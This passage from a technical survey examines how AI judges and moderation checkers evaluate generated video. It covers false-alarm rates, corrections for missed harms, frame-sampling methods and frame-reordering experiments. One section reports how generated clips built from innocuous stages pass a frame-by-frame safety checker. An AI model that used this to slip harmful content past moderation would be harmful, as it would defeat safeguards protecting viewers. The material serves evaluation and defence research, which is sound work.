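1 − (1 − f)^N.

With f = 1% and 50 chunks, this is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

The evaluator would have to cut the false-positive rate per chunk to about 0.02% to bring the rate for whole artifacts down to 1%, and the stricter threshold lowers recall. Suppose the scores of harmless chunks follow a bell curve and those of harmful chunks follow the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless chunks then catches 75% of harmful ones, while one that flags 0.02% catches about 29%.

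Errors within one artifact are seldom independent. A harmless run by a security team may mention exploits and stolen passwords throughout, and a judge that misreads one chunk will probably misread others. If the errors always coincided, the judge would flag all 50 chunks or none, and the false-alarm rate per artifact would stay at 1%. If no artifact had more than one false alarm, the rate would be 50%. Every other pattern gives a rate between these two. For example, suppose 10% of harmless runs concern security, and the judge wrongly flags a tenth of the chunks in those runs and makes no mistakes elsewhere. The false-alarm rate per chunk is still 1%, but the judge flags about 10% of harmless runs, including nearly all the security ones.

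Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of showing the judge a harm more than once. Suppose a harm is visible in three chunks and the judge catches it half the time in each. Recall would be 87.5% if the errors were independent, but it stays at 50% if the judge fails for the same reason in all three.

Sadhuka and colleagues' method assumes nothing about correlation within a run. It was built to detect runs that will end in a wrong answer, but it can also be used to detect harm. The evaluator runs the judge on complete harmless runs, records the highest suspicion score in each, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those maximum scores exceed it. By their formula, an evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is no more than 1% needs at least 299 harmless runs. With fewer, the method never flags anything.

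*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) also sets one threshold for whole sequences and tests it on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. The threshold kept false alarms within the chosen limit, but recall stayed below 80% because the safety classifier that produced the scores was not accurate enough. Both methods rely on new artifacts resembling those used to set the threshold. A threshold set on runs of 20 chunks will probably produce more false alarms on runs of 100.

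### How missed harms reverse a ranking

Let h be the true share of a model's outputs that are harmful, R the judge's recall and F its false positive rate. The share of outputs that the judge flags is

p = hR + (1 − h)F.

A benchmark that reports p, the share of outputs the judge flags, as the model's harm rate can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose 2% of model A's outputs are harmful and the judge catches 90% of them, while 4% of model B's are harmful and the judge catches 25%. With no false positives, the benchmark reports 1.8% for A and 1.0% for B, so B looks safer although it produces harm twice as often. The order flips whenever the ratio of the judge's recall on A to its recall on B (here 3.6) is larger than the ratio of B's harm rate to A's (here 2).

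Subsampling can create this difference in recall even when the judge is equally accurate on the frames it sees from both models. Suppose every harmful event lasts 0.9 seconds, the judge recognises every event that appears in a frame, and the benchmark takes ten evenly spaced frames per clip, as Potter and colleagues did. If A makes 10-second clips, the frames are one second apart and capture 90% of the events, whereas if B makes 36-second clips, the frames are 3.6 seconds apart and capture 25%, so B gets the better score only because its videos are longer.

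### Correcting for missed harms

If the evaluator knows R and F, solving the equation for h gives the true rate:

h = (p − F) / (R − F).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, introduced in 1978 for disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges, with R and F estimated from a *calibration set* of outputs that people have also labelled. If the judge has a 1% false positive rate on both models in the example, it flags 2.78% of A's outputs and 1.96% of B's. The correction recovers the true rates of 2% and 4%.

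*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula requires R to be greater than F. When the two are equal, the judge flags the same share of outputs regardless of how many are harmful, and the formula divides by zero. R equals F for an order-blind judge when the outputs are harmful clips and their harmless shuffles.

A small gap between R and F magnifies any error in estimating them. If the evaluator estimates F at 1.5% instead of 1%, the corrected rate for model B drops from 4% to just under 2%. An error of that size is quite likely, because even with 400 labelled harmless outputs, the estimate of F has a standard error of half a percentage point. Lee and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in R and F, and its width grows in proportion to 1 / (R − F).

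The correction allows the share of harmful outputs to differ between the calibration set and the test, but it assumes that the judge's chance of flagging a harmful output is the same in both, as is its chance of flagging a harmless one. If the evaluator measures 90% recall on model A and applies that figure to model B, B's corrected rate is 1.1% and the ranking is still wrong.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested judges that marked answers to biology questions as right or wrong, and found that one reversed the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Calibrating each model separately, with a method that relies more on human labels when the judge is weak, restored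 the right order but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, about three times its true size. Fiedler advises evaluators to report the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and to make weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ between models.

Calibration sets full of obvious harms cause the same problem, because recall is an average over whatever harms the set contains. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed in a high-risk group typically has lower sensitivity (the medical term for recall) in a lower-risk one. Similarly, *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports that language models detect explicit harm better than implicit harm, and that their recall rises with the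 share of the text that is harmful.

Suppose a judge catches 95% of obvious harms and 20% of brief or subtle ones. In a calibration set where 90% of the harms are obvious, its recall is 87.5%. If 30% of the harms in the tested model's outputs are obvious, its recall there is 42.5%. With a true harm rate of 4% and no false positives, the judge flags 1.7% of outputs. Correcting for the calibration recall gives an estimate of 1.9%, less than half the true rate. A larger calibration set with the same mix would narrow the confidence interval but leave it centered near 1.9%.

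The correction also fails if the people who label the calibration set see only the judge's frames, because it then divides by q instead of c × q. In the previous section's hypothetical benchmark, 54 flagged clips would give an estimate of 60 harmful clips (54 / 0.9) instead of 100.

Evaluators can't always check whether a judge's recall on the calibration set holds for other data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that decides whether two reviews of a scientific paper make similar points. The calibration set contained no pairs of human-written reviews, so the study assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for those pairs, and calls this "plausible but untested".

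An evaluator who can sort harms by type can avoid much of the problem by measuring and correcting for recall separately within each type. This does not work for a type that the judge never catches, because those harms add nothing to the flag rate however common they are. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an example from a food-ordering agent, whose automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The judge's notes described many such defects, but the developers had not connected its scores to the gate. The correction therefore had no flags to scale up, and only the human review revealed the defects.

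## Experiments on selecting frames when brief events have known times

The previous section's formula gives the chance that evenly spaced frames catch an event of a given length. It does not cover samplers that choose frames by their content, so researchers test these on videos with known start and end times for each event and count how often a selected frame falls inside one. Some also ask a model questions about the selected frames, which helps to distinguish events the sampler missed from events the model failed to recognize in the frames it was given.

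### How InfoShot chooses frames

*Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* describes InfoShot, a sampler from ByteDance. InfoShot divides a video into shots and keeps two frames from each, one that looks like the rest of the shot and one that doesn't. It doesn't need a question or a list of harms to choose them.

Suppose a video lasts 24 seconds and the judge can receive 12 frames, one for every two seconds. InfoShot first runs a small image-recognition network that turns each candidate frame into a list of numbers. Two frames are similar if their lists, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction.

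It then cuts the video into half as many shots as there are frames to select, which here means six. At each possible cut, it compares a few frames before the cut with a few frames after it and calculates

cut score = ½ (similarity within the "before" group + similarity within the "after" group) − similarity between the two groups.

A cut scores high when the frames on each side of it resemble one another but differ from those on the other side. InfoShot starts with the whole video as one segment and keeps making the highest-scoring cut until it has six segments.

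InfoShot gives each frame in a shot a typicality g, its average similarity to the shot's other frames, and a volatility v, which measures how much it differs from the frames right next to it. Both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the shot. The typical frame has the highest value of 0.7g − 0.3v, and the unusual frame has the highest value of 0.5(1 − g) + 0.5v.

Suppose an unrelated image appears for a fifth of a second in a steady scene. An ordinary frame might have g = 0.9 and v = 0.1, so its unusual score is 0.1. A frame at the edge of the unrelated image might have g = 0 and v = 1, so its unusual score is 1. InfoShot would pick that frame however briefly the image appeared, as long as the candidate frames included the image.

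### Planted images in SynFlash

To test samplers on very brief events, the ByteDance researchers built SynFlash, a set of 8,000 videos. Each video joins three ordinary clips and lasts under 30 seconds. An unrelated image appears at a random moment, typically for 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. The researchers based their four insertion patterns on brief frames they had seen in moderation data.

Every sampler could select one frame for every two seconds of video, or about 11 frames per video. The video-language model Qwen2.5-VL then used those frames to answer two multiple-choice questions about each video. One asked what the planted image showed, and the other asked whether it came before or after something else in the video.

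| Sampler | Hit rate | Correct on what the image showed | Correct on its place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 12.9% | 30.8% | 35.3% |
| VSUMM, which groups similar frames and keeps one per group | 46.7% | 47.4% | 46.0% |
| TransNet, which keeps the frames most likely to be shot transitions | 50.9% | 46.1% | 49.9% |
| InfoShot | 84.7% | 65.3% | 57.9% |

The results for even spacing are close to the formula's predictions. With frames two seconds apart, a quarter-second image has a 12.5% chance of appearing in one, and the measured hit rate was 11.2% in each of the two patterns with images of about that length. For the shortest images, which lasted about 0.1 seconds, the formula predicts 5%, but the measured rate was 10%. The researchers allowed a tolerance window when they counted hits, which probably explains the difference and may have slightly raised the other hit rates.

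Coverage explains most of the variation in scores on the first question. The question had four options, so a model that never saw the image would guess correctly about 25% of the time. If Qwen2.5-VL guessed at that rate when the sampler missed the image, it must have answered correctly on 66% to 73% of the videos where the sampler caught it, depending on the sampler. In the notation of the previous section, q stayed around 70% while c ranged from 13% to 85%. With even spacing, a better sampler would have raised the score far more than a better model would, but with perfect coverage this model would still have misidentified about three images in ten.

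InfoShot's hit rate was 34 percentage points above TransNet's, but its score on the order question was only 8 points higher. In one of the paper's examples, InfoShot selected a frame with the planted image, but the model still put the image in the wrong place. The researchers suggest that the selected frames left out too much of the surrounding video, which would make this a structure loss.

They also tested which of InfoShot's two frames was responsible for the hits. They kept the same shots and number of frames, but replaced the unusual frame with a second typical one. The hit rate fell from 84.7% to 1.0%. When they replaced the unusual frame with a random one, the rate was 8.7%.

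Two typical frames per shot therefore did far worse than even spacing. A representative frame resembles most of its shot, so selecting for representative frames misses a brief event almost every time. This matters for judges because many keyframe methods, including the common practice of taking one frame per scene, are meant to select representative frames.

Video-MME, a general benchmark of ordinary questions about videos, would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy was 67.2% with two typical frames per shot and 67.0% with either InfoShot's usual pair or even spacing. A developer who picked a sampler by these scores would have no reason to avoid the one that missed 99% of the planted images.

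Average similarity to the full video is an equally poor guide to whether the chosen frames include a brief event, because an event that fills 1% of a video contributes only 1% of the average. In one of the four patterns, VSUMM's frames represented the whole video very slightly better than InfoShot's by the researchers' distance measure, yet VSUMM hit 9% of the planted images and InfoShot hit 65%.

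SynFlash probably makes InfoShot look better than it is. The same researchers built both, and the planted images differ from their surroundings by design, which is what InfoShot is built to detect. InfoShot's default image-recognition network was also trained on ImageNet, the source of the planted images. InfoShot did slightly better with a different network, SigLIP, at 87.0%, so it does not depend on the default network, although SigLIP's training data may have included some of the same images.

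The planted images also showed everyday objects, not harms. A real harm may look much like the scene around it, as when one person in a moving crowd briefly draws a knife. The crowd's movement could then score as more unusual than the knife. InfoShot also keeps only one unusual frame per shot, so it can miss one of two brief events in the same shot.

### Longer events in violent and criminal footage

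To test on footage from outside their own benchmark, the ByteDance researchers used HIVAU-70K, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) assembled from two older collections for *Holmes-VAU*. One contains surveillance recordings of crimes and accidents, and the other contains violent scenes from surveillance cameras, car cameras, films and games. Five annotators marked the start and end of each abnormal event by hand.

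The samplers could select only one frame per ten seconds. InfoShot captured 63.8% of the events, compared with 60.6% for even spacing, 58.3% for VSUMM and 37.6% for TransNet. InfoShot captured every event in 60.0% of the videos, compared with 56.5% for even spacing.

InfoShot's lead over even spacing was thus 72 points on SynFlash but only about 3 points here, even though the samplers selected frames at a fifth of the rate used on SynFlash. The events in this footage are much longer, so even spacing does well without looking at the video's content. By the formula, an average hit chance of 60.6% with frames ten seconds apart implies that the events last at least 6 seconds on average, 20 times as long as a typical planted image in SynFlash.

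A lead of 3 points is about 44 of the 1,382 test events, and it might not hold on another set of videos. The researchers also counted only hits and did not ask a judge whether the selected frames showed violence or crime, so the experiment measures coverage, not recall.

TikTok has used InfoShot in its moderation pipeline, which processes billions of short videos a week. The researchers report "substantially higher recall" for brief harmful content but give no figures and do not say which sampler InfoShot replaced, so the gain could be close to the 3 points in the crime footage or the 72 points in SynFlash. The researchers acknowledge that higher recall can also bring more false positives and more work for human reviewers.

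### Samplers that follow a query

Adaptive Keyframe Sampling (AKS), Tang and colleagues' method from the first section, scores frames against a text query. A moderator usually doesn't know what a video contains, so *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* tested AKS with one generic query asking for a visual summary of scenes, objects, actions and notable moments. On SynFlash, AKS found 65.1% of the planted images, about five times as many as even spacing did. On the violent and criminal footage, it found 27.8% of the events, fewer than half as many as even spacing did.

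Event length can explain much of this reversal. A sampler that looks at content can pick out an image that appears too briefly for evenly spaced frames to catch. It loses this advantage when events last many seconds, and it can do worse than even spacing if it bunches its frames together. For example, 18 evenly spaced frames from a three-minute video are ten seconds apart and always catch a 15-second assault. If a sampler spends 12 of those frames on one busy minute, the other 6 are about 20 seconds apart across the remaining two minutes, and the assault can fall between them.

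Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that bunching is a problem in this footage. They trained a small network to score how abnormal each frame looked, then compared three ways of selecting frames for a model that describes the abnormal events. Taking the highest-scoring frames gave worse descriptions than spacing frames evenly, whether the model received 8, 16 or 32 frames. The best method placed more frames where the scores were high but added a constant to every score, so that quiet stretches still received some. With 16 frames, it did slightly better than even spacing with 32. The study scored descriptions by their word overlap with reference descriptions, which only roughly indicates whether a judge would flag the event.

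Other differences between the two AKS tests may have contributed to the reversal. The generic query did not mention violence or crime, and a more specific one might have found more events. The ByteDance researchers also first reported a SynFlash hit rate of 38.1% for AKS, then obtained 65.1% when they reran it with a new setup. They did not rerun the test on the violent and criminal footage, so the 27.8% may also be too low.

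GenS, another sampler in the comparison, uses a video-language model to identify the relevant frames, and its hit rate depended heavily on the query. With the generic query, GenS hit only 15.3% of the planted images. Given the question about what the image showed, with the four possible answers, it hit 65.0%. AKS gained less from that question, rising to 71.7%, and its hit rate fell to 60.6% with the question about order instead. Even with the question, neither sampler matched InfoShot's overall hit rate.

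Query-based selection also takes longer. On eight SynFlash videos, the median selection time on one Nvidia B200 chip was 0.86 seconds for InfoShot, 4.9 for GenS and 12 for AKS, excluding video decoding. At those speeds, selecting frames from a billion videos a week would require about 1,400 chips running continuously with InfoShot and about 20,000 with AKS. Even spacing took less than a thousandth of a second on an ordinary processor.

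### Brief events with many frames

*Moment-Video*, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests whether models can answer questions about brief events, often with far more frames per event than SynFlash allows. It has 1,000 videos, with a median length of 8 seconds, and one question about each. The questions ask whether something happened, how it moved, how many times it happened, or what changed as a result. The videos include sport, lightning strikes, screen recordings and games.

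For 300 of the questions, the researchers marked the start and end of every event needed for the answer. The median event lasted 0.54 seconds, and half of the questions required two or more events. People who watched the videos answered 84.3% of a sample of questions correctly. The best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% correctly.

Four of the models answered the questions at several frame rates:

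| Model | 1 frame per second | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.3% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 36.2% | 37.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.6% | 27.1% |

The two Gemini models improved by 9 to 11 points between one and five frames per second, and gained almost nothing at higher rates. This roughly matches the formula, since a half-second event has about an even chance of appearing at one frame per second and is certain to appear at five. But coverage does not explain why the scores levelled off below 40%, or why the smaller Qwen model improved by less than 2 points.

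Two reviewers judged whether the frames that five models received for each of the 300 questions contained enough evidence to answer it. At one frame per second, the frames showed only 42% to 44% of the events clearly. They contained enough evidence for 65 to 69 questions, depending on the model, because many questions required several events. At eight frames per second, the four open-weight models received frames with enough evidence for more than 90% of the questions.

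Those four models still got most of these questions wrong. Qwen3.5-27B had sufficient evidence for 291 questions, up from 69, but its accuracy on all 300 rose only from 26.0% to 27.3%. Nearly all of its remaining errors were reading misses. GPT-5.4, the one closed model in this check, improved more, from 22.3% to 32.7%, but it also got most of the questions with sufficient evidence wrong.

A correct answer does not prove that the sampled frames showed the necessary evidence. At one frame per second, the models answered 20% to 24% of the questions correctly when the frames showed none of it, presumably by guessing or from the surrounding scene.

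Liu and colleagues then asked three models to give the start and end times of the events that supported their answers. The models received at least one frame from about 97% of the events, but the best model located all the necessary events for only 30 of the 300 questions. An event counted as located if the predicted and true intervals overlapped by at least half of their combined span. Each model's accuracy was 13 to 16 points higher on questions where it located every event. Locating the events may not have caused the higher accuracy, since events that are easy to locate may also be easy to understand.

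The way models receive a video can change which one scores higher. Seed-2.0-Pro scored 39.6% when its provider's software processed the video, but 24.0% when it received at most 64 frames at one frame per second. With the same change, the smaller Seed-2.0-Lite rose from 31.3% to 33.1%, scoring higher than Pro. The provider does not disclose how its software selects frames, so the 39.6% is a score for the model and that software together.

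### Why keyframes helped in one test and not in the other

Choosing frames by content barely changed accuracy on *Moment-Video*. Liu and colleagues gave three open-weight models 64 frames per video, selected by even spacing, by a version of AKS, or by another query-based method called A.I.R. Compared with even spacing, the two query-based methods changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, and they lowered it more often than they raised it.

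This seems to conflict with SynFlash, but the frame budgets were very different. In a *Moment-Video* clip of median length, 64 frames are about an eighth of a second apart, so a half-second event spans about four of them. In SynFlash, the frames were two seconds apart and the planted image usually lasted less than a third of a second, so most images fell between frames. Even spacing covered 582 of the 609 marked events in *Moment-Video*, which left only 27 for a better sampler to find. AKS covered 567 and A.I.R. at most 562, so both missed some events that even spacing covered.

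Even a perfect sampler would not have solved the problem. For 43 of the questions, the three models received every frame of the video, and the best model answered 13 correctly.

Studies of longer videos fit this explanation, because the same number of frames leaves much longer gaps. With 128 frames, a query-based method in *MarKey* (2026) scored 3.8 points higher than even spacing with one model and 4.2 points higher with another. In a one-hour video, 128 evenly spaced frames are 28 seconds apart, so many events can fall between them. *Wavelet-based Frame Selection by Detecting Semantic Boundary for Long Video Understanding* (2026) also reports gains over even spacing, the largest with only 8 or 16 frames. Both papers measured accuracy on general questions about videos, not on harms.

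An evaluator can therefore estimate whether selecting frames by content is worthwhile by comparing the length of the shortest harm of interest with the gap between frames. If the harm is much shorter than the gap, selecting by content can greatly raise coverage. If the harm lasts several times as long as the gap, evenly spaced frames already capture it, and a failure is more likely to come from how the judge reads them.

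### Counting events with a newer model

Liu and colleagues tested Gemini models up to 3.1. In *The Low-Frequency Trap*, Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the later Gemini 3.6 Flash on simple computer-generated videos. The program that drew each event also recorded its exact time. The model had to count up to 12 events in a 24-second video. The events were a ball hitting a wall in one set of videos, a shape blinking in another, and an object changing state in the third.

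The model counted the ball's bounces correctly in 19.6% of videos at one frame per second, 29.3% at four frames per second, and 68.6% when the researchers supplied frames centred on each bounce. Baskar and colleagues caution that the number of supplied frames can reveal the number of bounces, so the last figure is weaker evidence than it appears that coverage was the main problem.

They also asked the model when each event happened and compared its answers with the true times. At four frames per second, in nearly all the cases where the model counted correctly, most of the times it gave did not match the bounces. The same was true with the centred frames. More frames improved the final answer without making the model's account of the video more accurate. A judge may similarly flag a harmful video for a reason unrelated to the harm, and an evaluator who looks only at the verdict would count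 that as a success.

The model got 37.1% of counts right for changes of state but only 6.4% for blinks. After a change of state, the new state stays on screen until the next change, so a later frame can still show that something happened, whereas a blink leaves no trace. The videos also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persistence, but the same distinction probably applies to harms. A frame taken after an assault may show an injured person on the ground, while one taken after a threatening gesture may look normal.

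### Keyframes that depend on the video file

Some samplers take a video file's keyframes, which are the frames stored in full. To save space, the file records the other frames as changes from neighbouring frames. The encoding software chooses the keyframes, often at scene changes or fixed intervals. Reading only keyframes is quick, but the selection depends on settings chosen by whoever made the file.

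Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Bug Frame Retrieval from Gameplay Videos Using Vision-Language Models*, checked by hand whether any stored keyframe showed the bug in each of 247 videos that developers had attached to bug reports for a shooter game. Every video contained a clearly visible bug, but with the files as submitted, the keyframes showed it in only 66.0% of them. The extraction software returned no keyframes for 46 videos, and for another 38 it returned keyframes that missed the bug.

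The researchers then encoded every video again with the same settings, and coverage rose to 98.8%, although the events in the videos had not changed. The number of keyframes rose only from about 6 to about 10 per video, out of a median of 551 frames. If two video generators save their files with different settings, a judge that relies on stored keyframes could miss more harms from one than from the other, which can reverse their ranking.

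The 98.8% coverage is weaker evidence for keyframes in general than it seems. Ten keyframes in a nine-second video is about one per second, and nearly half of them showed the bug, so most of these bugs were visible for much of the video. Lu and colleagues did not test evenly spaced frames, which might have done about as well.

The last step of their system gave GPT-4o the keyframes and a description of the bug, and asked for the frame that best showed the bug. The model's first choice was correct for 169 of the 247 videos, or 68%, although nearly all of them had a suitable keyframe available. The paper's headline accuracy is higher, at 89%, because the calculation counts only videos where the model returned no frame as failures and leaves out those where it returned a wrong one.

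Results varied with the type of bug. GPT-4o's first choice was correct for 40 of 49 videos with faulty lighting or shadows, but for only 20 of 38 with performance problems, most of which were drops in frame rate. Lu and colleagues note that a single frame often cannot show an object flickering, even when people notice it easily during playback.

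## Experiments that reorder video frames

Researchers can measure how frame order affects a judge's verdict by showing it the same frames in different arrangements. Shuffling keeps every frame but destroys the sequence. Reversal keeps each frame next to the same neighbours, so movement stays smooth, but every action runs backward. Showing the frames one at a time removes all connections between them. The frames themselves are identical, so any change in the verdict must come from the arrangement.

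A changed verdict can still be hard to explain. Shuffling makes a video jumpy, which may change the verdict even when the harm doesn't depend on order, so reversing the frames is a useful second test. An unchanged verdict is also ambiguous, because the frames' content can reveal their original order. A judge that sees a whole vase and a broken one can tell which came first, however the frames are arranged. Sadhu and Cooper (2026) warn in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* that a shuffle test measures only the advantage of receiving frames in order, which is just part of what a model understands about time.

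### Clips that pass a frame-by-frame checker

Cao and colleagues, who proved that pooled frame scores do not depend on frame order, also tested how often this matters in generated videos. They took 52 T2VSafetyBench descriptions of harmful actions made up of innocuous stages. They used LTX-Video, an open video generator, to make four clips from each description. Each clip had 97 frames and lasted about four seconds.

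The checker, an image classifier called Q16, scored eight evenly spaced frames from each clip one at a time and blocked the clip if any score was above a threshold. A judge, the video-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then received the same eight frames together, in order, and rated how strongly the clip showed harm on a scale from 0 to 100. A rating above 50 counted as harmful.

For 17 of the 52 descriptions (32.7%), at least one of the four clips passed the checker and was harmful according to the judge. This percentage excludes harmful clips that the checker blocked, so it is not the checker's miss rate. Of the 208 clips, 26 (12.5%) passed the checker and were judged harmful. If those 26 had been spread randomly across the descriptions, about 41% of descriptions would have had at least one, so some descriptions probably produce such clips repeatedly. In a smaller test with four other generators,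 between 29% and 46% of descriptions had at least one such clip.

To find out why clips had passed, the researchers scored all 97 frames of 107 of them, pooled from every prompt version they tried. In 35 clips, Q16 flagged a frame that the checker had skipped, so these are coverage misses. In the other 72, Q16 flagged no frames, and most of these are probably structure losses.

Both counts are approximate. The eight frames were a little over half a second apart, so a brief unsafe moment could fall between them. But scoring 97 frames gives Q16 about 12 times as many chances to raise a false alarm, so some of the 35 clips may contain no unsafe frame. Some of the 72 may be misses in which a weak classifier misjudged the frames it scored. When Qwen2.5-VL examined 29 clips of this kind one frame at a time, it flagged 7 of them.

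The threshold is a larger source of uncertainty. Cao and colleagues set it so that Q16 would flag 5% of harmless clips, but they had only 30 harmless clips, so one or two of them largely determined the threshold. Resampling the 30 clips gave thresholds from 0.28 to 0.88, compared with the 0.45 they used. Over that range, the share of descriptions with a harmful clip that passed varies from 27% to 62%. Even 27% is high, but the 32.7% is not a precise estimate.

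The checker is also a reconstruction, which Cao and colleagues assembled from publicly documented tools because companies do not reveal how they moderate generated video. Their results apply to scoring sampled frames separately, and a service that analyzes several frames together might do much better.

They ran the same test on 71 descriptions of harm that depends on context, where innocent elements become harmful only when a viewer connects them. None produced a clip that passed the checker and was rated harmful by the judge, and rewording the prompts raised the number to at most 3 of 71. These low counts don't show that the checker catches such harms, because the generator may have failed to depict them or the judge may have missed the connection, and either failure would have made a clip count as harmless.

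### How people judged the same clips

Cao and colleagues then asked people about 61 clips that had passed the checker but that the judge had rated harmful, along with 64 harmless clips for comparison. They recruited 110 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and assigned 22 to each of five versions of the clips. Nobody saw the same clip in two versions. Participants rated harm from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a rating above 50 as a decision to block.

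| What participants saw | Blocked, clips judged harmful | Blocked, harmless clips | Judge's average harm score for the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% | 65 |
| The judge's eight stills | 59.8% | 4.6% | 66 |
| Whole video, shuffled | 16.0% | 4.6% | 50 |
| Whole video, reversed | 12.9% | 5.0% | 40 |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% | Not scored |

Frame order made a large difference to people's verdicts. The majority verdict differed between the ordered and shuffled versions of 37 clips, and for 35 of these, the majority blocked the ordered version but not the shuffled one.

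The flicker of shuffled video might explain some of that, but it can't explain the even lower rate for reversed clips, which move smoothly. Viewers often don't notice a reversal. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people mistook 39% of reversed three-second clips of everyday events for forward ones. A viewer who makes this mistake sees a different, ordinary event. For example, a shove played backward can look like one person pulling another upright.

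Participants blocked the eight stills, which make up 8% of the frames, 85% as often as the whole video. Participants who saw all 97 frames in random order blocked far fewer clips. Eight frames were therefore enough to convey most of the harm in these clips, but the checker missed it because it scored each frame separately. Giving a judge the same eight frames together would require no extra sampling.

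Eight stills would probably do less well on harmful videos in general than on the clips in this study, which were included because a judge had already found harm in those eight frames. If a clip's harm showed only in the movement between frames, the judge would probably have rated it harmless, and participants would never have seen it.

People blocked 9.8% of single frames, but they would catch more if they reviewed all eight of the checker's frames separately, because each participant saw only one frame per clip. The 9.8% also combines two kinds of clip. People blocked 13.7% of frames from clips where Q16 had flagged a frame that the checker skipped, and 5.4% from clips where Q16 had flagged none of the 97 frames. The 5.4% is about the same as the rate for harmless clips, which supports the view that the harm in the unflagged clips lies mostly in the sequence.

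The study gives some support to the judge's definition of harm. A majority of participants also blocked 87% of the ordered clips that the judge rated harmful. Cao and colleagues use this rate to lower the 32.7% to 28.5%. The adjustment assumes that the judge was as reliable on the clips behind the 32.7% as on the 61 in the study. But those 61 were the clips whose files the researchers had saved, and none came from the unaltered descriptions used for the 32.7%. The adjustment also corrects only for clips that the judge wrongly rated harmful, and including any harmful clips that the judge missed would raise the figure.

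### A detector that uses order

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the judge could detect harm that depends on frame order, by measuring how well its scores separated the ordered clips from their shuffled versions. They report the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen ordered clip scores higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

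The judge's AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.84 for the participants' ratings. Max-pooling the scores of all 97 frames gives an AUC of exactly 0.50, as the earlier proof implies.

The 0.74 probably makes the judge look better than it is, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because the same model helped choose the clips. Each clip was included because the judge had scored its ordered version above 50, and some of those scores would have been high by chance. When the judge rescored 64 saved clips with the frames still in order, it rated only 87.5% of them harmful. Some of the drop after shuffling may therefore come from how the clips were selected.

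A moderator also has to distinguish harmful videos from ordinary uploads, rather than from shuffled copies of the same clips. The judge rated none of the 64 harmless clips harmful, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show how often it would wrongly flag harmless videos on a large service.

The judge also relied less on frame order than people did. It rated 54% of the shuffled clips harmful, whereas a majority of participants blocked only 11% of them. The instructions may have contributed, because the judge was told that the frames were in temporal order and asked about an unsafe action that emerges only from the sequence. The judge may also have inferred the original order from the images, or flagged some clips for their general appearance. A judge that receives frames in order can therefore reach the right verdict without relying much on that order.

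### Which questions depend on order

Liu and colleagues shuffled the frames for all 1,000 questions in *Moment-Video*, their benchmark of brief events. Accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points for Qwen3.6-27B, 2.4 for InternVL3.5-30B and 5.2 for Gemma-4-31B. The effect depended on the type of question:

| Change in accuracy after shuffling | Qwen3.6-27B | InternVL3.5-30B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
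| Whether something happened | +0.7 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| How many times it happened | −10.4 | −3.4 | −9.1 |
| How it moved or unfolded | −8.4 | −1.6 | −2.6 |
| What changed as a result | −5.9 | −4.7 | −3.5 |

Reordering the frames did not affect accuracy on questions about whether something happened, since the small gains amount to one or two questions out of 135. But the models did need to see the event. When the researchers removed the frames that showed it, on a subset of 300 questions, accuracy on this type of question fell by 10 to 15 points.

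Sparse harms should behave like these questions, because one clear frame can reveal a graphic injury, for example, wherever that frame falls in the sequence. A sequence harm is more like the questions about results, which require the judge to connect what came before an event with what came after.

Counting accuracy fell most in two of the three models, although shuffling frames does not change the number of events. To count events, a model has to recognise that several consecutive frames belong to one event, and shuffling separates those frames. The fall in accuracy therefore reflects lost continuity as well as lost order. A judge looking for repeated blows or threats could have the same difficulty.

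Other studies have found smaller effects or none. Sadhu and Cooper tested four open models, before and after further training, on simulated collisions and real videos. Each model received eight frames. In 38 of 41 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between ordered and shuffled frames included zero. But the intervals were typically about 10 points wide, so the study could have missed effects as large as some of those in *Moment-Video*.

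When shuffling the frames does not change a model's score, either the questions do not depend on frame order or the model ignores it. *What Happens When* (2025) favours the first explanation for many video benchmarks, because leading models of the time still scored well when the frames were shuffled. The researchers suspect that the models recognised familiar situations from individual frames and guessed the rest.

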